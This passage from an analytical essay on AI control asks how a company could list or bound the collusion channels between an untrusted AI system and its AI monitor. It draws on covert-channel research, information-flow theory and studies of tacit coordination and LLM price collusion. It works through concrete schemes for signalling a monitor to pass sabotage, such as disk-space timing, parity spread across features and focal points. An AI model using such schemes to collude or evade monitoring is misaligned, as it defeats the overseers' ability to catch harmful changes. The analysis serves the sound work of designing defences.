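The pointer has to reach the receiver, presumably as a changed value or a well-timed packet, so history channels would fit the two main patterns of 2025. But the sender transmits only a negligible part of the message directly. Suppose the company had listed "changed values" and dismissed the item because the untrusted system could alter only a few bits a day unnoticed. A history channel would fall under that item, so the list would have no gap. The company could still underestimate how much information the channel could carry, because it counted only the altered bits, not what the monitor could learn from the traffic they pointed to.

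## What did computer security learn from searching for covert channels?

A company that wants to list every route between two AI systems faces a problem that computer security researchers have worked on since 1973. That year the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. In Lampson's examples, the program could leak the data by writing it to a file, encoding it in the customer's bill, locking and unlocking a file that another program keeps trying to open, or computing so heavily that another program can detect the load on the machine. He reserved the name "covert channel" for paths like the last one, which nobody intended for communication. As Millen recounts in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, researchers later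 extended the name to paths that use stored data.

The US Department of Defense made searching for covert channels a condition of its higher security ratings. Its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, came out in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explained what each class required of developers. Class B2 required a thorough search for storage channels, in which the sender changes something stored on the machine and the receiver detects the change. Class B3 added timing channels, in which the sender changes how long something takes for the receiver. The top class, A1, also required formal methods. Evaluators would not accept an ad hoc, undocumented search, because they had to be able to repeat the developer's method on their own test cases.

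The search for covert channels is a close precedent for listing collusion channels, because a covert channel also needs a sender and a receiver that cooperate. Security researchers assumed this cooperation from the start.

### A table of everything shared

Before 1983, most methods of finding covert channels were ad hoc. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* proposed a table that analysts could fill in from an English description, a formal specification or program code. The analyst lists everything that more than one process can read or change, and splits each item into attributes, because two processes may see different aspects of the same file. The attributes are the rows of the table, and the operations that processes can perform are the columns. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it.

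In an invented example at the software company, the untrusted system saves drafts and submits changes. A housekeeping program schedules the nightly backup based on free disk space. The monitor reads the backup schedule and scores changes.

| Attribute | Save draft (untrusted system) | Submit change (untrusted system) | Plan backup (housekeeping) | Read schedule (monitor) | Score change (monitor) |
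|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft text | M | R | | | **R** |
| Submitted text | | M | | | R |
| Free disk space | M | | R | **R** | |
| Backup time | | | M | R | |

The next step adds the two marks in bold, which record indirect reads. The monitor reads the backup time, which the housekeeping program chose after reading the free disk space. The backup time can therefore reveal something about the disk, so the analyst adds an R for free disk space under "Read schedule". Likewise, the submitted text depends on the draft text, so "Score change" gets an R for draft text. In general, if one operation reads an attribute that another modifies, the analyst gives the first operation all of the second's Rs. The analyst repeats this until no new marks appear, and Kemmerer calls the result the transitive closure of the matrix.

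Any row with both an M and an R is a candidate. Kemmerer allows four verdicts on it: the two processes already have a legal channel, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or there is a potential covert channel. Free disk space is a potential covert channel. The untrusted system can save a huge draft, the housekeeping program then postpones the backup, and the monitor sees the new time. If a late backup means "pass tonight's change", the untrusted system can send the monitor one bit a night. Before the closure, the submitted text was the only thing that the untrusted system changed and the monitor read.

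To confirm a candidate channel, the analyst must find a scenario in which the two processes could use it, including a way for them to synchronize. Kemmerer wrote that this takes imagination and insight into the system.

The submitted text counts as "legal", so an analyst who followed Kemmerer would not examine it further. The company can't stop there, because an odd phrase in a comment is sent as part of that text. Millen treats this kind of steganography as a separate problem from covert channels. The matrix can therefore help the company fill in its class of unpermitted media, but it helps little with permitted media and not at all with shared background.

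### What the table leaves out

Kemmerer wrote that the matrix can increase the assurance that the analyst has found all channels, "although it does not guarantee it". A program can compute the closure, but people have to supply the rows, columns and first marks. The invented table has no row for processor temperature, so the closure cannot reveal a channel that uses it. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) describes the method as "comprehensive but incomplete" because it does not specify how to identify the shared resources and the operations that access them.

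In Kemmerer's own example, a toy system with eight file operations, the table changed depending on how the system was described. When he moved from plain English to a formal specification, the table gained a new attribute because he had to specify where an operation put its result. He also pointed out that a set described as having no size limit can overflow on a real machine, and that a process can detect the overflow.

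Gligor reports a comparison that quantifies such gaps for three internal variables of Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system. One matrix came from the reference manuals, and an automated tool then analysed the source code of a secure version. The manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations that the manuals did connect with the variables, the tool added more than half of the marks. Three variables are a small sample, but they show that a careful analyst with the wrong documents can miss a lot. Gligor recommended searching the source code even for class B2, which did not require it, and including the hardware in any complete analysis. Such searches were laborious, and one manual analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

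Other tools made the opposite error and flagged too much. One tool flagged 68 suspicious flows of information in SCOMP, a Honeywell system, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Overcounting is the safer error for anyone who wants a complete list, but someone still has to separate the real channels from the false alarms, and may dismiss a real one by mistake.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security that does without a list of channels. One process is noninterfering with another if nothing that it does makes any difference to what the other sees. In Gligor's notation, let *w* be a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from process *Y*. Let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* then receives, and let *w*/*X* be the same sequence without any of process *X*'s inputs. Then *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if, for every such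 sequence,

*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*).

Nobody can check every possible history separately, so Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the task to checking single steps. Two states of the system are equivalent for *Y* if *Y* can't tell them apart, now or later. *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if and only if every input from *X* leaves the system in a state equivalent, for *Y*, to the state before.

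A proof of noninterference rules out every channel in the model, including those nobody has described, because any channel from *X* to *Y* would make some output of *Y* depend on *X*. It reaches the conclusion of the argument by elimination without a complete list of channels, but it requires a model that includes everything *Y* can observe.

Noninterference is also a very strict condition. The company can't require that the untrusted system have no effect on what the monitor sees, because the monitor's job is to read that system's changes. It could require that the monitor have no effect on what the untrusted system sees, but then rejected changes couldn't go back to the untrusted system for correction.

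### Two methods on one design

In *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System* (1987), Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues applied both methods to an abstract model of the design for the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, a computer intended to keep information at different security levels apart.

The UC Davis course uses noninterference to expose a channel in the instruction for creating objects such as files. A process with high clearance either creates an object with an agreed name or does nothing. A process with low clearance then tries to create an object with the same name, write a 1 into it and read it back. If the name is free, the low process reads 1. If the name is taken, the attempt fails without an error message, but the low process reads nothing, which reveals the failure. Deleting the high process's action would change what the low process reads, so the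 design violates noninterference.

With the matrix, the analysts found two channels, one through an object's assigned security level and one through its assigned type. The course does not match these with the creation channel found using noninterference, so the matrix's higher count is no reason to think that noninterference missed something. The methods differ more clearly in what they require and produce. An analyst can start a matrix from an informal description, but it only points to attributes that deserve a closer look. Noninterference gives a definite test, but it requires a formal specification or possibly source code, and Gligor found it impractical to apply by hand to large systems. In this case, both methods started from the same abstract model, so even perfect agreement between them would have been no evidence about channels outside it.

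The exact definitions of the property and the model matter too. A companion paper, *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (Haigh and Young, 1987), reported that the abstract model satisfied its version of noninterference. This need not contradict the discovery of the creation channel, since the property or the version of the model may have differed. But a reviewer who read only "the model satisfies noninterference" would have had little reason to expect that channel.

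### Why timing channels escaped

Neither method handled timing channels well. In the lecture *Detecting Covert Channels*, Young, a member of the 1987 team, states that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer had been more hopeful and had given minimum criteria for timing channels as well as storage channels. For a timing channel, the sender and receiver must share access to an attribute, both must have a clock, and the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute. They also need a way to start and to stay synchronized.

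*Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) gave a counterexample to Kemmerer's criteria. Several programs wait in a queue for the processor, with the receiver behind them. The sender uses up resources that the programs ahead of the receiver need, which changes how long they run. The receiver gets the message from the length of its own wait. It does not have to detect a change in any shared attribute, and the sender needs no clock to produce the delay. An analyst who used Kemmerer's criteria to reject candidates would have rejected this working channel. So even if a systematic method starts with a good list, its rules for rejecting candidates can remove working channels.

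He and Gligor also explain why timing channels are so hard to find in code. For a storage channel, the analyst looks for one statement that alters a variable and another that reads it. Timing channels have no such clear sign, because almost any branch in a program might change the response time, since its two sides may take different times to run. Deciding in general whether two pieces of code always take equally long is as hard as the halting problem, which no program can solve. He and Gligor therefore assume that the two sides always differ and accept the resulting false alarms. Their method still can't find channels that depend on how the hardware is configured.

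Even the border between storage and timing channels was unclear. In an example from the UC Davis course, two virtual machines share a disk. One moves the disk arm, and the arm's position determines the order in which the other machine's two read requests come back. No clock is involved, so this is a storage channel by the usual definition, but the receiver could measure the delay instead, which would make it a timing channel. Whether anyone had to look for the channel could depend on its label, because class B2 of the Orange Book required a search only for storage channels.

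### Correct proofs and incomplete models

Millen learned early what relative completeness means in practice. He had just proved that the kernel (the core) of an experimental secure operating system satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules about who may read and write what. Then the kernel's designer explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the access rules did not cover signaling through the quota.

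Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, exposed a far larger omission of the same kind. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program continues as if those instructions had never run. But the data they fetched stays in the cache, a small and fast memory. In a Spectre attack, the attacker induces wrong predictions that make another program briefly read a secret and fetch a memory location that depends on it. The attacker then measures which location has become quick to read. Meltdown exploited a related weakness, mainly in Intel processors, that let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory.

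Researchers had known for years that caches leak information through timing. But most software models left out the instructions that sent the signal in Spectre, because the processor ran them speculatively and then discarded their results. An engineer could have proved that a program never reads past the end of an array, and the proof would have been valid for every execution in the model, but a processor vulnerable to Spectre could still read past the end.

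The information-flow proof for seL4 supports a relative claim that has held up. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference. They assumed that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and they stated that the proof does not cover timing channels, so timing needed a separate argument. Spectre and Meltdown therefore did not refute the theorem, although a machine that runs seL4 may be vulnerable to such attacks.

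Researchers have since worked on that argument. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues added what they called time protection to seL4. The kernel divides shared caches between programs, clears other internal processor state when it switches between programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time. Some leakage remained on Intel processors, apparently because software had no way to reset every component. Nils Wistoff and colleagues later added a reset instruction to an open-source processor. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that time protection works in a general model of an operating system, provided that the system can divide or clear every part of the hardware that affects timing. Whether a particular chip meets this condition is a much narrower question than whether any timing channel exists, but it is still hard to answer when the manufacturer keeps the design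 secret.

### Tolerating small channels

Engineers could not remove every channel they found. Programs that share a processor can affect each other's waiting times, whatever the operating system does. Lampson suggested in 1973 that a customer who could accept some leakage might settle for a limit on how much the covert channels carry. Developers came to estimate the capacity of each channel they could not remove, and could then slow the channel down, record its use or leave it alone. Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without error, and Millen (1987) proposed it as the measure of a covert channel.

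A channel's estimated rate depends heavily on how the sender encodes the message. Kemmerer calculated rates for an idealised timing channel in which switching between programs takes one millisecond. Sending one bit per turn gives 998 bits per second, and sending eight gives 6,369. With 16 bits per turn, the delays become so long that the rate drops to 243. Gligor told analysts to assume that only the sender and receiver are running. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but they may not be running when the channel is in use.

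*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also said that, where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Millen later made fun of these figures. He wrote that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable, while a channel running at one bit per second would leak a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes.

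The thresholds suit collusion even less well. If the company's untrusted system submits 5,000 changes a day, it needs only 13 bits to signal to the monitor which one to pass, which takes 13 seconds at one bit per second. Small channels were also tolerated partly because they were hard to use. According to Millen, an attacker had to plant a program, have it find and encode the secret, run a receiver at the same time and avoid setting off alarms. In this case, the company has already deployed both the sender and the receiver itself.

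The Orange Book also did not require developers to consider the combined effect of channels, so ten channels of 0.9 bits per second each could all pass, even though together they might carry 9 bits per second.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that systems handling several security levels needed fundamental changes in architecture. According to Millen, they had an idea for a system that would share data from a disk server with no covert channels. Nobody built it, and he suspected that sponsors were more comfortable continuing to believe it couldn't be done.

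## Can information flow be bounded without naming every channel?

A company doesn't need to name every channel if it can limit everything that passes between two AI systems. Suppose a monitor receives only one whole number from 1 to 8 each day from the untrusted system it watches. The untrusted system can then convey at most one of eight messages a day, even if the two systems use a code that nobody has thought of. The company would still need to prove that nothing except the number gets through.

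### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The units for such limits come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The entropy of a quantity *X* measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the value *x* and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a number from 1 to 8 has 3 bits if all eight are equally likely. A verdict that comes out "safe" 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because anyone can nearly always guess it.

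If one system sends *X* and another receives *Y*, the mutual information between them is the amount by which *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

Here *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains after seeing *Y*. The mutual information is zero if *Y* reveals nothing about *X* and equals *H*(*X*) if *Y* reveals *X* exactly. Capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by changing how often it sends each value. Shannon showed that capacity is an upper limit on the rate at which messages can get through with a given accuracy, as Moskowitz and Kang explain in *Covert Channels* (1994).

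Mutual information and capacity can differ enormously. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a 64-bit password. If the password is random, the answer to a guess is almost certainly "wrong", so on average it reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. Yet the capacity is one bit, because the program would leak that much if "right" and "wrong" were equally likely. An untrusted system can choose how often it sends each signal, so capacity is the safer measure.

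Nobody can learn more from *Y* than the entropy of *Y*, so capacity is at most log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of distinct observations the receiver could make. This generalizes the argument about the eight numbers.

### Two analysts and three outputs

In *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, Browne (1994) used a toy system to show what analysts can miss if they study channels one at a time. At each clock tick, the system reads two secret bits, I₁ and I₂, and produces three public bits, O₁, O₂ and O₃. The secret bits affect only the parity of the public bits (whether the number of ones is even or odd).

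| I₁ | I₂ | Each even pattern (000, 011, 101, 110) | Each odd pattern (001, 010, 100, 111) | Chance of even parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/56 | 11/56 | 12/56 (21%) |
| 0 | 1 | 13/72 | 5/72 | 52/72 (72%) |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/32 | 7/32 | 1/8 |

Someone who watches only two outputs learns nothing about the secret bits. If both secret bits are 0, for example, O₁ and O₂ are both 0 with probability 3/56 + 11/56 = 1/4. The other three combinations also have probability 1/4, and the same is true for any other secret bits, because each combination always includes one even and one odd pattern. A single output is 0 half the time, whatever the secret bits are. Every channel with fewer than three outputs therefore has zero capacity.

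Someone who watches all three outputs can count how often the parity is even. If the secret bits stay the same for long enough, this frequency reveals both of them. With Browne's probabilities, the three outputs together have a capacity of about 0.29 bits per tick. Gligor had suggested adding the rates of individual channels as the easiest way to approximate their combined effect, but here those rates add up to zero.

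Browne imagined two analysts who study smaller channels because they find the whole system too complex to analyse directly. Analyst A's long list includes channels with several outputs, but none of them involves O₂. Analyst B's much shorter list covers all three outputs. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity, but neither list includes the three-output channel that leaks.

Browne nevertheless called B's list complete and A's incomplete. Someone who recorded everything on B's channels would have all three public bits and could work out the parity. A did more work, but A's channels provide only O₁ and O₃, from which nobody can recover the parity.

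### What makes a set of channels complete

Let *s* be the protected information, *v* what an observer is allowed to know and *o* the output that the observer can see. Browne treats a channel as any function of this output. Let *c* be what all the channels in a set show together. The set is complete if

P(*s* | *o*, *c*, *v*) = P(*s* | *c*, *v*)

for all possible values and for every probability distribution from which the secret might come. In words, someone who has seen the listed channels learns nothing more about the secret from the rest of the output.

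A complete set in this sense need not contain every channel. Browne compares it to a basis in geometry, a few directions from which one can build all the others. He also proves that adding channels to a complete set keeps it complete.

His conservation law is an equivalent test. A set of channels is complete if and only if

output uncertainty = covert channel uncertainty + noise

for every "fully informed onlooker". This is someone who knows at least everything they are allowed to know and observes every tick. Some of these onlookers may also know part or all of the secret, and the test depends on them. Real noise is just as unpredictable to someone who knows the secret as to someone who doesn't. If knowing the secret makes the supposed noise easier to predict, the noise carries information about the secret.

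The toy system shows the difference. Suppose the four pairs of secret bits are equally likely. One onlooker doesn't know the secret bits, and another knows both are 1. Each cell below splits the output uncertainty, in bits per tick, into the part the channels account for and the remainder.

| Set of channels | Onlooker without the secret | Onlooker who knows the secret | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
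| Parity of all three outputs | 2.91 = 0.91 + 2.00 | 2.54 = 0.54 + 2.00 | Yes |
| O₁, O₂ and O₃ (analyst B) | 2.91 = 2.91 + 0 | 2.54 = 2.54 + 0 | Yes |
| O₁ and O₃ (analyst A) | 2.91 = 2.00 + 0.91 | 2.54 = 2.00 + 0.54 | No |

With A's channels, the remainder is 0.91 bits for the onlooker who doesn't know the secret and 0.54 bits for the one who does, so it can't all be noise. With the other two sets of channels, the remainder is the same for both onlookers.

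The law gives no basis for choosing between complete sets. Parity alone attributes two bits per tick to noise, while B's set attributes none. Browne preferred sets that attribute more to noise, because they leave less to attribute to the covert channels, but he acknowledged that his theory did not address how to find such sets.

### A complete list that still leaks

Browne separates two problems. The scope problem is whether the analyst has found enough channels to capture the whole flow of information. The quantification problem is how much information those channels carry together. Analyst B has solved the scope problem but not the quantification problem.

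Suppose a company used B's list in a safety case. It could truthfully report that the list is complete and that each channel on it has zero capacity, yet the system would still leak information. The argument by elimination fails because outputs that carry nothing individually can carry information together.

Testing larger combinations of outputs doesn't settle the matter either. Browne proved that, for any number of outputs, a system could leak information through all of them together but not through any smaller group. He found it somewhat reassuring that the leak in his construction seemed to shrink as the system grew. He suspected that analysts who had found many weak channels might be able to cap the probability of a strong one.

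That may hold for accidental dependencies, but a deliberate sender can do better. Suppose the untrusted system controls three features of each change: whether the comment ends in a full stop, whether the number of lines is even, and whether it submits the change in an even second. It chooses the first two at random, then sets the third so that the number of "yes" answers is even if the monitor should pass the change regardless, and odd if not. Any one or two features look random, but all three together carry a full bit. The same method works with 300 features and still leaks one bit per change.

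Browne also considered building a complete set by adding channels until the listed channels and a source of noise are enough to generate the system's output. He noted that there may be no easy way to tell whether the list has reached that point or to find the next channel if it hasn't, and that the procedure may never end. In some cases, finding a channel that leaks may be the only way to show that a list is incomplete.

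He therefore advised starting with a design whose channels engineers can characterise by proof. In an architecture he called Mode Security, a system spends most of its time in one of several fixed modes, and only noise affects its output between mode changes. All covert information must then pass through the mode changes, so engineers can concentrate on measuring those.

Browne also proposed looking for a "Remainder Theorem" that would bound how much information a nearly complete set leaves out. Such a theorem would be very useful to a developer who doubts that a list is complete, but Browne did not supply one.

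### A boundary that everything crosses

The whole visible output is always a complete set by Browne's definition, because nothing else remains to observe. The software company could therefore treat everything the monitor can observe as a single channel. It would then have to show that all of this output crosses a boundary the company controls, and that its model includes every output. If Browne's analysts had worked from a model without O₂, O₁ and O₃ would have been a complete set for that model, but the real system would still have leaked.

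Timing is easy to leave out when bounding information flow. Suppose the untrusted system may send the monitor one 8-bit letter an hour and can choose the second in which to send it. Choosing among the hour's 3,600 seconds adds up to 11.8 bits, more than the letter carries. A gateway could remove this channel by delivering a letter at the same second every hour and sending a blank one if the untrusted system has sent nothing.

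*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds such a boundary into the software that runs AI agents. An agent's tools can reach files, the network or other programs only with a token for that kind of access. Each letter has a fixed width, which limits how much one agent can leak to another through the letter's contents, but engineers must still count or rule out leaks through timing, the number of letters and shared files. The work includes machine-checked proofs about the code, but they do not cover every assumption, including the assumption that the build process prevents programs from forging tokens.

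A narrow answer format also limits how much information can pass. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that protects an agent from hidden instructions in material such as emails. A separate model with no access to tools reads the email and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer limits the email's influence to one bit, and a policy may let the agent take a consequential action based on it. But FIDES's rule for combining labels gives two yes-or-no answers the same label as one, although together they can carry two bits, so limiting the total requires someone to count the answers.

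Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network packets out of their model. They also leave out implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action carries the information. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports a test on 40 cases of implicit flow, in which FIDES detected 17 and the paper's own tool detected 37. The test is a little unfair to FIDES, because Costa and colleagues did not claim that it prevents implicit flows, but it shows how much can go undetected when a model leaves out a type of flow. Costa and colleagues also assume that the AI models are trustworthy, which a control safety case cannot do.

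The software company's monitor still has to read the code, and a change of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, can carry up to 16,000 bits. The company could have another model read the code and give the monitor 20 yes-or-no answers, but that model would then do most of the checking, and the company would have to ask whether it might collude. The return path from the monitor is easier to restrict. If the monitor sends a one-bit verdict per change, always at a fixed time, 5,000 changes a day carry at most 5,000 bits.

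### When one bit is enough

Capacity measures how many messages a receiver can tell apart, which has little to do with how much damage a message can do. For example, a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is only one bit, but a single wrong "safe" can let a harmful change through.

Averages can make a dangerous signal look negligible. If the untrusted system marks one change in 5,000 as the one to pass, the signal carries only about 0.0027 bits per change on average. If the company limited hidden information to an average of 0.01 bits per change, the signal would use less than a third of the limit.

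A long-run rate can also understate how much a channel leaks in a short time. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that sends its first bit in one tick, the second in two, the third in four, and so on. It needs 2ⁿ − 1 ticks for *n* bits, so its average rate falls towards zero and its capacity is zero. But it sends four bits without error in 15 ticks. Another of their example channels also has zero capacity, although it sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that.

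Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It would specify the length, speed and accuracy of the covert messages a system may tolerate. Gligor had written that a channel that carries a fixed amount of information and then stops would seem irrelevant unless the amount was large. This makes sense for someone protecting a large archive. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from those that fail only if the leak continues at a high enough rate. A monitor that one agreed sign can defeat belongs in the first group.

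A limit on total bits is still useful if the attack needs more bits than the limit allows. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) describes a measure of leakage based on an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. With this measure, a channel that allows *N* different observations can multiply that chance by at most *N*. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that extends this limit to other ways of scoring the attacker's success.

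Suppose the monitor can wrongly pass only one change a day without attracting attention, and can't tell by itself which of the 5,000 changes contains the sabotage. Its chance of picking the right one is 1 in 5,000, and a one-bit hint can raise that to at most 1 in 2,500. But if the two systems only need to agree whether to attack today or tomorrow, one bit can raise their chance of agreeing from 50% to 100%.

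To use this kind of limit, the company should count the possible observations instead of relying on a capacity estimate. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) points out that mutual information and capacity can both be smaller, by an arbitrarily large factor, than a more cautious measure called maximal leakage. The logarithm of the number of possible observations is always at least as large as all three.

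The calculation about the 5,000 changes also assumed that the monitor needed a hint. A capable monitor might recognise the sabotage while reading the code, and would then only have to follow a policy of letting it pass. Two copies of one model might settle on that policy without exchanging any message, so the harmful change could get through even if the company limited hidden messages to zero bits.

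## Can systems coordinate without communicating?

Two friends who lose each other in a museum may both walk to the main entrance because each expects the other to think of it. They don't communicate, so a list of communication paths would not cover how they coordinated. Two AI systems could coordinate the same way by relying on their shared background, which is a separate class in the partition of collusion channels.

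### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed such cases in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the term "focal point" for the option that people converge on. In one of his informal experiments, 42 people each chose heads or tails, and would win if their choice matched that of an imaginary partner given the same instructions. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, according to Abitbol's *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (2009).

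A common measure of such results is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. If *n* people play and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Two of Schelling's players picked at random would match with probability (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75, compared with about 0.5 if everyone had tossed a coin. The gain over chance can be much larger when there are more options. Two people who each pick a random whole number from 1 to 100 match once in a hundred tries on average, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Two people from a group that split evenly among those three would match about a third of the time.

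Such matching is compatible with noninterference in both directions, since nothing either player does changes what the other sees. The players match because something earlier, such as a common culture, influenced both choices.

Some of this matching may come from similar habits rather than coordination. Mehta and colleagues (1994), whose work Abitbol also describes, separated the two in an experiment with 178 people. They told some players just to pick an answer and others to try to match a partner. The players who just picked matched more often than chance, and those who tried to match did so more often still. The second group's extra matching depends on people working out what a partner would choose.

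Language models also converge on the same answers without contact. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) put such questions to more than 20 models and compared their answers with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick an answer, guess what someone else would choose, or coordinate. In the main comparison, which used seven open-weight models, the models matched each other more often than people did when they only had to pick. Their lead shrank under the other two instructions, and people in Nottingham clearly did better than the models. Trying to coordinate therefore helped people more than the models, whose agreement seems to come largely from similar tendencies.

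More reasoning did not help the models either. One of them often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, but the strongest models of late 2026 may reason better about a partner than the open-weight models in the main comparison.

### High prices without an agreement

Economists have studied coordination without explicit communication mostly in markets. Suppose two sellers each earn *H* per period if both charge a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns a larger profit *D* once, after which both charge the competitive price forever and earn only *N*. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value that a seller puts on a profit one period later, relative to the same profit now. Keeping the high price pays if

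*H*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (*D* − *H*)/(*D* − *N*).

If *H* is 10, *D* is 15 and *N* is 6, sellers with δ of at least 5/9 have no reason to undercut. They don't need to discuss prices, as long as each can see the other's price and expects retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn something similar by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each action is likely to pay in the long run and updates it after every attempt. In the basic version, two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. Nobody had told them to collude or given them any knowledge of the market. For each setting of the learning parameters, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions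 and measured the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller once the programs have settled, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit under full collusion. The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the parameters.

High prices alone could result from a failure to learn, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old level. This punishment made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which could not punish price cuts, charged close to competitive prices.

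Only prices passed between these programs. An engineer looking for communication paths could easily leave prices out because they are part of doing business. The pricing experiments therefore expose a different gap from Schelling's. Two systems that interact repeatedly can coordinate through the ordinary results of their work alone.

Language models reach prices above the competitive level much faster than the Q-learning programs, which took about 850,000 periods to settle at a typical setting. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but not that the competitor was also a program. Over 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, prices ended above the competitive level. Under the instructions that stressed profit and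 didn't mention undercutting, total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

The agents' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's plans, and the agent's prices rose. A later version of the study also found high prices with GPT-5.2. Nobody knows which part of a model's training leads it to avoid price wars, but textbooks on competition are an obvious candidate. If so, these agents had background knowledge that the Q-learning programs lacked.

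### From the laboratory to the market

Critics of the early experiments objected that real firms would not use such programs, because training them is slow and costly and competitors could exploit them. Calvano and colleagues themselves called the time scale an open issue. This objection largely does not apply to language models, because they come already trained.

A newer objection is that experiments usually pair identical agents, whereas real sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, which were agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed the "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

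| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

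Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. This result is relevant to any company that monitors an untrusted system with a smaller model from the same family.

How a developer deploys the model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. They ran seven conventional learning programs in every pairing for ten million periods, and 25 of the 28 markets ended near the competitive price. Language model agents that set one price per period, and saw the raw history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high against a copy of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of their own profits and periodically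 chose a set of prices and the probability of charging each. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They conclude that auditors who examine only the model and its prompt will miss part of what determines prices.

There is little evidence from real markets. According to Keppo and colleagues, companies began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to be available. They cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted them. This finding is consistent with tacit collusion, but it concerns earlier software, not language models.

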